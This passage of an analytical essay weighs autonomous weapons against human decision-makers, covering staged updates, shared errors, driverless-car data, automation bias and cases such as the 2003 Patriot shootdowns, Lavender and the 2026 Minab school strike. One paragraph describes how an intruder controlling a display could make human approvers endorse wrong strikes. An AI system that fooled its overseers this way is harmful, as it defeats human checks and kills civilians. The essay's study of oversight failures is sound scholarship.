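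Staged updates are a cheaper way to keep many machines from failing together. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending new files to a small group of computers first and checking for trouble before moving on to larger groups. This would very probably have limited the damage in July 2024, because the affected computers crashed almost at once. But a staged update reveals a fault only if the first machines meet the conditions that trigger it. Knight Capital had installed its new code in stages over several days, and the faulty server caused no trouble until the New York Stock Exchange opened the trading programme that the code was for. Similarly, testing an F-22's software over Nevada would not have revealed the fault that appeared at the International Date Line. Staging also delays urgent corrections.

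Limits on area, time and ammunition are more dependable, because they work even if nobody has foreseen the fault. A Harpy that picks the wrong radar can destroy only that one, because it is itself the missile. If an army gave each of the 50 imaginary drones two missiles instead of eight and allowed only ten drones to be active at once, the most wrong strikes they could make before the army had to stop and check would fall from 400 to 20. But something other than the software that may fail has to enforce the limit. Knight Capital had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to anything that could stop the trading.

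A weapon limited to two missiles is less useful than one with eight, and a ship under attack by dozens of missiles may need every interceptor it has. Such limits therefore suit weapons that search for targets better than weapons that defend against a sudden attack.

Requiring a person to approve each strike can also limit the damage from a failure. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* calls for "human circuit breakers", modelled on the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. It also warns that a software kill switch is useless if the weapon has stopped obeying commands. In 2003, crews who could reach their Patriot missile systems were able to shut them down after the systems had hit friendly aircraft.

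### People err together too

The comparison so far has assumed that people's errors are independent, which favours people. Scharre argues that human diversity gives armies a natural resilience, and that it is "extremely unlikely" that thousands of people across a battlefield would make precisely the same mistake. But armies work hard to make soldiers act alike. If headquarters orders every checkpoint to treat cars that cross a certain line as hostile, and the line is in the wrong place, soldiers at every checkpoint may fire on innocent drivers. High-reliability organisations also try to reduce differences between operators, which prevents individual errors but may make shared ones more likely.

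A mistake in shared intelligence can mislead far more people than a mistake in one checkpoint's orders. In 2003, armies invaded Iraq partly because intelligence agencies had wrongly judged that it had chemical and biological weapons. Trusting the same machine can also mislead many people. An Army investigation of the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft criticised its crews' culture of "trusting the system without question".

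People can sometimes stop a chain of failures. In 1979, someone left a training tape in a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and officers believed a Soviet attack had begun until they checked the early-warning radars, which showed no missiles. The following year, a faulty chip caused a similar alarm. Commanders told Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, that 2,200 missiles were on their way, and he was about to inform President Carter when NORAD realised the alarm was false.

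Suppose that in one operation in a hundred, a false report leads half of the thousand soldiers to attack the wrong people, while the other half notice that something is wrong. If the soldiers' ordinary error rate is 1.5 per cent, they still average about 20 errors per operation, but their worst operations now produce about 500. That removes much of their advantage over the machines in the extreme case.

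But an army would probably give its machines the same false report. If they all acted on it, they would fail together in about two operations in a hundred instead of one, and their average would rise to about 20, the same as the soldiers'. Machines with good sensors might detect the false report more often than the soldiers did. Replacing soldiers with machines therefore removes a shared human error only if the machines can detect it, and it adds any software faults the machines share.

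## Whether humans decide any better

A machine that fails in all these ways may still be the better choice if people fail more often or do more harm. Several experts on robots or war think machines are already the better choice for some lethal decisions and will become so for others.

### The case for the machine

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin says he thinks modern war puts soldiers in conditions "under which no human being was ever designed to function". He cites a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. About one in ten said they had mistreated civilians or needlessly damaged their property.

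His most important argument is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who sees a man reach under his coat may have a second to decide whether to shoot, and he could be killed if he waits. A robot can wait to see whether the man pulls out a gun or a phone. If it is a gun, the army may lose a machine. The extra time gives the robot an advantage even if it recognises guns no better than the soldier does.

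Arkin also argues that robots feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge, and could combine information from many sensors faster than a person. In his view, they could also avoid "scenario fulfillment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. He suggests that a robot serving alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and that its presence alone might prevent some.

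The argument about self-protection is good, but it applies equally to remotely piloted drones, whose operators are in no danger. It therefore supports keeping people out of danger, but not necessarily letting machines make the decision. It is also weaker when the robot has soldiers behind it, because somebody may die if it waits.

Arkin is more cautious than his critics sometimes suggest. He had tested his own prototype only in simulation. He expected robots to outperform soldiers eventually, "but not soon and not easily", and wanted them to work beside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations. He supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He disagrees with people who want to rule the weapons out before anyone knows whether they would save civilians.

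The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. In an example he takes from Human Rights Watch, a soldier meets a frightened mother and her children, who are playing with toy guns. Heller accepts that a person could recognise the fear and the game, and that a machine might not. But he argues that the soldier may well shoot the children if they are fifteen, he meets them in the middle of a battle, and he is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently watched a friend die.

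Heller supports this with psychological research. In one experiment, Kevin Fleming and colleagues showed American military cadets a face, then briefly showed them a man holding a gun or a harmless object such as a drill. The cadets mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional dress. Heller also cites a 2002 study in which people playing a shooting game mistakenly shot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. He describes the players as police officers, but they were mostly students. When the same researchers tested police officers a few years later, they found much less bias in the decision to shoot. Training may therefore correct some human errors better than Heller allows.

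In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it obeys the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do, and would require the state that wants to use it to prove this. He thinks machines may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities.

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, comes to a similar view in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). People need about half a second to react even when they are paying full attention, and under time pressure they tend to overlook relevant information. She says a Tomahawk cruise missile is already more accurate than a pilot against buildings, bridges and other fixed targets. But she wrote that machine vision was still far too unreliable for moving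 targets. A program might recognise a school bus on the road but not one lying on its side, and vehicles often end up in odd positions in war. Image recognition has improved since 2019, but armies would still have to show that it works on the targets they expect to meet.

Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of human control at the moment of attack. Senior people would decide in advance which targets are legitimate and under what conditions. Engineers would have to prove that the weapon identifies such targets better than people do in similar circumstances, and that it is well protected against hackers. She thinks commanders would be obliged to use a weapon that passed. Heller supports the idea because the people who program and activate a weapon can work slowly, after a night's sleep, and debate with their colleagues.

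But people also make serious mistakes when they have plenty of time. Cummings herself describes how an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 instead of a supply warehouse about 500 yards away, killing three journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and reviewers did not notice the error. Even when planners have time to prepare, they may rely on faulty maps, and they cannot know who will be in the street when the weapon arrives.

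### Three mistaken attacks

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an Iranian airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the crew shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. They had reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing, despite the correct computer data that Ding describes. An operator also picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft at the airport, because he had not moved his equipment's search area. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part.

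Arkin treats the disaster as an example of scenario fulfilment, while Heller attributes it to people trusting a machine too little. Ding's account of the missing altitude display suggests that a better display would be a simpler remedy than either autonomy or more trust. The case supports Arkin's claim that a program would not have misread the altitude. But the program would still have needed a rule for an aircraft that flew towards a warship during a battle and did not answer the ship's warnings. The ship's radar could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter, so a badly chosen rule could have led to the same deaths.

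On 14 April 1994, the pilots of two American F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down. All 26 people aboard died. A controller on an American radar aircraft had allowed the helicopters into the zone, but the controller talking to the fighters did not know this. According to Cummings, one government investigation counted 130 human errors contributing to the accident.

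The fighter pilots had flown past the helicopters in clear weather to look at them. They had also tried to identify the helicopters electronically, but the crews were using the wrong code for the zone because nobody had told them to change it. An autonomous fighter that relied on the code might have fired without a visual check. But a well-designed network would have relayed that the helicopters were there. So a machine could have avoided this accident or caused it sooner, depending on what information its designers gave it.

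Both crews had only minutes to decide and believed they might be in danger. The people who ordered the drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 had more time, and the drone's crew was in no danger. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. The military had intelligence that another attacker would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in the city. It followed one for about eight hours and watched the driver load what seemed to be explosives but were probably containers of water. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children.

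General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, initially called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake about three weeks later, after journalists had investigated. The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. He also said the video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, but the people watching it at the time had not noticed.

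Software might have spotted the child, but it might also have followed the same car, because people would have given the software the same description. The strike shows that distance and time are not enough to make people decide well. It raises doubts about the view that having a person watch a screen solves the problem, and also about Arkin's argument, because the drone's crew had the freedom to wait that he considers such an advantage for robots.

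These three attacks killed 326 people, but we can't tell from them how often people make such mistakes. Investigators write long reports when a ship shoots down an airliner, whereas a crew that recognises an airliner and holds its fire seldom leaves any record. Better figures also leave out the correct decisions. Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, nearly a quarter, but this is a share of deaths, not of decisions. Soldiers would be remarkably reliable if 35 in a million of their decisions about whether to shoot led to such deaths, but not if 35 in a thousand did.

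Heller reports that one of his critics, the lawyer Marta Bo, raised this problem of missing statistics. He calls it a legitimate concern, but replies that laboratory studies show how likely soldiers are to make mistakes and that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot. But the laboratory studies had students or cadets glance at photographs, which is quite different from being on patrol, and shooting accuracy doesn't show whether soldiers chose the right target. The evidence shows that people make terrible mistakes, but it doesn't give an error rate to compare with a machine's.

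### A Ranger's opposite conclusion

Ray Ramos made such a mistake and still thinks people should decide. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009, when he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers. They had been fighting for twenty hours. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave permission to fire, and his men wounded two other Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

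Ramos thinks software might have helped him by combining the reports and pointing out contradictions. He also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but he believes they cannot replace a person in close combat on the ground. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and Ramos says soldiers work out which from the child's behaviour and the surroundings. In his view, a computer only compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has seen before.

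His own story is weak evidence for this. He had elite troops, air support and several sources of information, and his judgement still failed. All his sources agreed, so he had little reason to hesitate, and a machine with the same reports might have fired too. His argument requires only that a machine would do worse in most such situations, not that he judged well that day, but one error by an exhausted platoon leader is not enough to settle whether it would.

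Ramos and Heller disagree less than their titles suggest. Both expect machines to do well in the air and at sea long before they do well in a city. Heller treats the remaining gap as something to measure, while Ramos thinks it comes from the nature of computing and won't close with more data. Ramos may be right, but the fact that computers process pixels doesn't prove it. Chess programs beat people without understanding what it means to lose, and a program that compares patterns could similarly make fewer mistakes than a person who understands what a child is.

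### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars provide much better data than weapons, because people drive the same streets and the authorities record their crashes. A peer-reviewed study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, published in Traffic Injury Prevention in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Crashes with suspected serious injuries or deaths were 85 per cent less common, but there were so few of these that the true reduction could plausibly have been anywhere from 39 to 99 per cent.

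The researchers worked for Waymo, so it is worth looking for other evidence. The insurer Swiss Re, working with the company, compared claims for which the driver or car was liable over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars are new and well maintained, so Swiss Re also compared them with recent models driven by people. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent.

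The comparison has other limits. Waymo chose cities with little snow, and the 2025 study left out motorways. The human figures include drunk, tired and reckless drivers, which is fair if robotaxis replace the average driver but makes them look too safe if they replace sober professionals. The result also depends partly on researchers' estimate of how many minor human crashes went unreported. Remote staff can advise a Waymo car when its software can't interpret a situation, so some of the credit for its safety record belongs to people. Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles for researchers to measure their death rate well.

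Crash rates can also miss failures that affect a whole fleet. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped and blocked the streets, and the company suspended its service. Crash rates would not count harm to a patient whose ambulance was stuck behind the stopped cars.

Even after allowing for all this, reductions of 80 or 90 per cent are hard to explain away. Some machines make decisions that can kill people, in public and among pedestrians, and injure far fewer people than human drivers do, so humans do not always make such decisions better.

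It is much harder to generalize from cars to weapons. Fighters may try to look like civilians, whereas pedestrians want cars to notice them. Drivers agree that nobody should be hit, so a car can usually slow down when in doubt, but a weapon has to hit some people and spare others. An army may also never find out who was in a house it destroyed, while Waymo learns about nearly all its mistakes.

### What a fair comparison needs

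To be compared fairly, the machine and the people must do the same task in the same conditions. Wood's point about reliability applies to soldiers too, since a sniper who is excellent in open country may do badly in a crowd. Comparing the machine with a tired recruit is fair if it would replace tired recruits, but not if the army would otherwise send a rested crew or could improve its crews by giving them more sleep and clearer displays.

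Figures from another setting can be misleading. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, point out that Heller supported his confidence in machine vision partly with a promotional video for a scanner that detects hidden weapons in places such as shopping malls. Its maker claimed nearly 95 per cent certainty. Suppose this means that the scanner is wrong about 5 per cent of armed people and 5 per cent of unarmed people, and that it checks 1,000 people, of whom 10 are armed. It will flag nine or ten of the armed people and about 50 of the 990 unarmed people, so about five in six of the people it flags will be unarmed. That may be acceptable if a guard then searches their bags, but not if a weapon fires at them. Soldiers might do even worse, so the comparison needs their error rates for the same crowd.

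A fair comparison also has to count every kind of harm. A weapon that never fires kills no civilians, but the soldiers it was supposed to protect may die. One that kills fewer civilians may hit more friendly troops. The comparison should include rare disasters too, because a machine that does less harm on average can still cause worse disasters, and a short trial will probably miss them.

Finally, few armies have to choose between unaided soldiers and fully autonomous weapons. Heller reports Bo's argument that many states are combining people and computers, and he accepts that researchers should study such teams, although he thinks some poorer states will simply replace soldiers. If software helps people avoid mistakes, as Ramos suggests, an autonomous weapon has to outperform people who use that software, not only soldiers with ordinary weapons. The teams also have to be tested against soldiers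 with ordinary weapons, because automation bias could make the teams perform worse.

Armies could collect some of this evidence without letting a machine kill anyone. They could run the targeting software on the same video that crews are watching, record when it would have fired, and compare its decisions and the crews' with what investigators later learn. This would also capture the occasions when people rightly held their fire. It wouldn't show how an enemy would behave once the machine was in use, and its accuracy would depend on the quality of the investigations.

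### Replies to Arkin

No field data support Arkin. No army has published evidence that an autonomous weapon distinguishes civilians from fighters better than soldiers do in the same conditions. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that one eventually will "an article of faith", and add that the companies making the most confident claims have a financial interest in them.

Heller replies that his critics have as much faith in people as he has in machines, and that his own view is at least falsifiable. He says he would happily join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines could not do better than people. But a prediction that machines will eventually do better is hard to falsify, because its supporters can always wait longer. His rule for using the weapons is much easier to test. If the state must prove its case before using a weapon, missing data count against using it now, but not against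 continuing the research.

Another reply is that machines make errors no human would make. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Very few human drivers would have moved the car after seeing her go under it.

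Heller asks whether the kind of error matters to a dead civilian, and it doesn't. People also do things that no machine would do unless someone programmed it to, such as killing prisoners out of revenge. A machine that makes strange errors can still be the safer choice if those errors are rare enough. But strange errors cause practical problems beyond the difficulty of knowing which situations to keep the weapon out of. Civilians who know to raise their hands and move slowly near a nervous soldier may not know how to avoid being misclassified as a threat by a machine. Testers are also more likely to miss these errors because they are hard to imagine in advance.

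Critics also worry that states will use force more often if attacking is cheap and doesn't endanger their own soldiers. If an autonomous weapon halves the number of civilians killed in each attack, but the army carries out three times as many attacks, civilian deaths rise by half. Heller says the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that states will go to war more readily. He thinks it may be stronger than critics realise, because fewer civilian deaths would also make war easier to accept. But he points out that most weapons of the past century have had the same effect. Remotely piloted drones also keep soldiers safe, so this is mainly an objection to making war easier and doesn't show that people choose targets better than machines. Still, Arkin cannot conclude that fewer errors per attack will mean fewer civilian deaths without knowing how many attacks there will be.

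### The version that survives

The premise that humans decide better does not always hold. A Tomahawk finds a mapped building more accurately than a pilot does, people are often too slow to stop an incoming rocket, and Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers. The psychological evidence also makes it unwise to assume that a soldier will use his judgement well just because he has it.

A narrower version of the argument still holds, which is that nobody has yet shown that a machine is better than competent people with good equipment at telling fighters from civilians in unfamiliar and changing surroundings. Cummings and Heller could both accept this, and so could Arkin, who never claimed that his prototype was ready. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the machine to decide, which is reasonable when a mistake kills someone who never agreed to the risk. But it could become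 false for one task after another as evidence comes in, probably at sea and in the air first. It therefore supports keeping machines from making these decisions for now with many weapons, but not permanently.

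## Whether a human approver catches the machine's errors

Many people who would not let a machine decide whom to kill would let it propose a target if a person must approve it. Scharre calls this approval a "natural fail-safe" because the controller can stop a failing weapon before it does more damage. But approval helps only if the person can tell that the machine is wrong.

### Petrov's false alarm

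The most famous case of a person overruling a machine is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile on its way, then four more, and gave the information its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

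He later gave several reasons. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Other operators told him they had detected no missiles, although his instructions were to go by the computer. Still, he told the BBC thirty years later that he had thought the odds were about even, and had known he was right only after more than 20 minutes passed and nothing happened. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

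Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack, though people often say he prevented a nuclear war. He could not launch anything himself. His report would have gone to senior commanders and political leaders, who could have waited a few minutes for the ground radars, which would have shown nothing. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would have used nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. But the leaders would have had very little time, and relations with the United States were very bad after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

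Petrov's case proves that a person can reject an error that a machine reports with high confidence. One success can't show how often people do so, because that also depends on how many such errors people have faced.

### A simple model

Suppose a machine recommends strikes and is wrong with probability p. When it is wrong, the approver rejects the recommendation with probability d. A wrong strike happens only if the machine errs and the approver misses the error, so the rate of wrong strikes is

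p(1 − d).

| Machine's error rate (p) | Share of errors the approver rejects (d) | Wrong strikes per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10 |
| 5% | 20% | 40 |
| 5% | 0% | 50 |
| 1% | 10% | 9 |

With the same machine, a poor approver lets through four times as many wrong strikes as a good one. People tend to check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right, so improving the machine can make its approver worse. In the last row, p falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but d falls from 80 per cent to 10 per cent, so a costly improvement to the army's machine reduces wrong strikes only from ten to nine.

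The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and some real figures are much worse. Military Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, on Maven, a system that helps American forces process intelligence and choose targets. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, its rate fell below 30 per cent. If strike recommendations were wrong 40 per cent of the time, an approver who caught 80 per cent of the errors would still let through 80 wrong strikes per 1,000 recommendations. But recognising an object is only one step towards recommending a strike, and Maven may have improved a lot since then.

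Approvers also reject correct recommendations, which the formula leaves out. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an approver who rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the correct ones will make 40 justified refusals and 95 unjustified ones. About 70 per cent of the refusals would be mistaken, and a commander who looked into them might press the approver to refuse less often, even though the approver had prevented 40 wrong strikes.

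A faulty weapon may also repeat the same mistake. In the earlier example of the drone with eight missiles, the controller wrongly approved one strike on a friendly radar and refused the next. If the controller has only a 20 per cent chance of refusing each strike, and stops the drone after the first refusal, it will hit 3.3 friendly radars on average. That is slightly worse than the three it hit when the controller could only interrupt it. With an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the average falls to 0.25. Keeping a person in the loop can therefore be no safer than having an attentive person on the loop if the one in the loop is inattentive.

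### What makes approvers miss errors

Haste is the most obvious reason approvers miss the machine's errors. An approver with a few seconds can check that a recommendation looks normal but can't look for evidence against it. A heavy workload has much the same effect. Someone who has to judge 100 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than five minutes for each, even without breaks, and will probably give the last ones less attention than the first.

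Trust lowers d more gradually. If a machine has been right 200 times in a row, checking its next answer seems like a waste of effort, and usually is. Too little trust can also be dangerous, as when the crew of the Vincennes misread correct data.

The approver may also see only what the machine shows. If a program marks a building as a barracks based on an old photograph and displays that photograph, the approver may study it for an hour and still agree. More time doesn't help much when the person and the machine rely on the same mistaken information.

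An attacker who controls the display can push d close to zero. The malware at Natanz hid its damage this way, and GAO's testers took over the terminals of a weapon system. An intruder with such access could make a line of refugees look like an enemy column to the approver. A careful approver would then be as likely to agree as a careless one, unless he could check the target through a source the attacker had not reached. Approval is therefore a much better defence against malfunctions than against a successful hacker. It also needs a radio link if the approver is far away.

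### The Patriot in 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, although people were supervising the batteries both times. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this could happen. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot and other air-defence systems for more than 35 years.

The Patriot can run in semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, or in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator halts it. Its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, because Iraqi Scuds arrived too fast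 for a person to manage each step. According to Hawley, the Army came out of that war with unwarranted trust in the automatic mode. He warned against it in 1992, without effect.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar picked it up. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification signal but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the airspace. With about a minute to decide, they accepted the computer's identification and fired, killing both airmen.

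A British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq might have had. It also found that the Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado changed course.

After this, commanders wanted a chance to check targets again before the Patriots fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. The officer did not know, or forgot under pressure, that the batteries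 were still in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired at the false track, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The commanders had deliberately added a step that required a person to act, but that person did not realise that the order amounted to permission to fire. In the model, d was zero because nobody was judging a recommendation.

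These two cases made up 2 of the Patriots' 11 engagements in the war, or 18 per cent. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down roughly one in every 20,000, though many of those aircraft never came near a Patriot. The terrible rate of 2 in 11 is more relevant to how far the decision to fire can be trusted, while the fairly reassuring rate per sortie is more useful to a pilot wondering whether it is safe to take off.

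The general in charge of the Army's air-defence school described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" when he asked for advice. Hawley blamed naive trust in the system, poorly prepared crews and the Army's failure to see that supervising an automatic weapon is a different job from operating a manual one. He has become less optimistic about automated weapons over the years, mainly because he finds the human side harder to fix than the technology.

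### Experiments on automation bias

Accident reports leave out the errors that approvers caught, but experimenters can plant a known number of errors and count how many get through.

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study of 80 students who performed a simulated flying task. All of them had gauges that they knew to be accurate. Half also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention, and they knew it was imperfect. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had only the gauges. When the aid told students to do something that the gauges contradicted, they obeyed about 65 per cent of the time, so they caught the aid's error only about 35 per cent of the time.

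Professionals can also miss a machine's errors. In a related simulator experiment with airline pilots, Mosier and her colleagues displayed a false message that an engine was on fire, while the other instruments showed the engine running normally. Every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

A 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in *Radiology* comes closest to measuring d in skilled work. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists of every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20 per cent of the time and the most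 experienced about 45 per cent. Some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion but picked another wrong grade, so d may have been a little higher than these last two figures.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger test of a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants in the study, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

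The pattern is a concern for armies, because a short introductory course might turn soldiers' healthy suspicion into misplaced confidence. However, the participants were members of the public, who had no commander to answer to and whose decisions put nobody's life at risk.

The experiments make it unlikely that d is usually near 100 per cent, but they don't measure it for soldiers approving strikes. Laboratory subjects may take less care than someone whose mistake could kill civilians. But experimenters plant many errors, while a weapon's approver may go months without seeing one, and rare errors should be easier to miss.

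### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described an Israeli military system called Lavender, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. A check of a sample had found that about 10 per cent were mistakes. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mostly to make sure the person was a man.

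If this is accurate, the approval was close to useless. Checking that a target was male would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. With p at 10 per cent and d near zero, nearly 10 per cent of the people officers approved for attack would have been wrongly identified. A 10 per cent error rate across the whole list would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, although the army did not attack everyone on the list.

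The Israeli military rejected the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that the database existed, but the 20-second and 10 per cent figures come from unnamed sources. No outside investigator has published the records that would settle the dispute.

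### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while The Intercept (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

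Nearly everything known about how the school became a target comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to a naval base next door. Bloomberg later interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, and other outlets have summarised its findings. Satellite images from 2017 and 2018 showed new walls around the school, bright paint and a football pitch. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

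The role of AI is in dispute. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven too much and expected it to notice old or contradictory intelligence. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data and there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News also says nothing indicates that Maven malfunctioned or decided on the attack by itself. Central Command declined to comment when reporters asked in March whether AI had been involved (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

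The same mistake could have happened without any AI, as it did in 1999 when American planners relied on bad maps of Belgrade. If Maven contributed, it was probably by making staff less likely to catch the error. Those who thought the software had already checked the data would have had less reason to check it themselves, and they also had less time.

The case also suggests that several approvers may not be much safer than one. American targeting normally involves analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. If five reviewers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing an error, only about 3 per cent of errors would get past all of them. But if all five consulted the same database entry labelling the site a "naval base", they might all have missed the error for the same reason. According to The Free Press Journal, the people involved in the Minab strike remained highly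 confident that the site was military.

A specialist in civilian harm might have checked other sources. Officials said that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and that none of them reviewed the site, though the rules did not require a review. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that the strike was not "a blameless mistake", because the laws of war require armed forces to take all feasible precautions. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

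Software may also help catch errors. Palantir has reportedly added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies, and one unnamed person said the functions had already found some. But staff who know about these functions may be even more inclined to leave the checking to Maven.

The Pentagon's findings could resolve much of this, but it had not released them by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said officials wanted to wait until after the elections. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

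### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, people caught an AI system's mistake only just in time. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, for CNN) describes an intelligence report, circulated through the American military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to intercept the ship.

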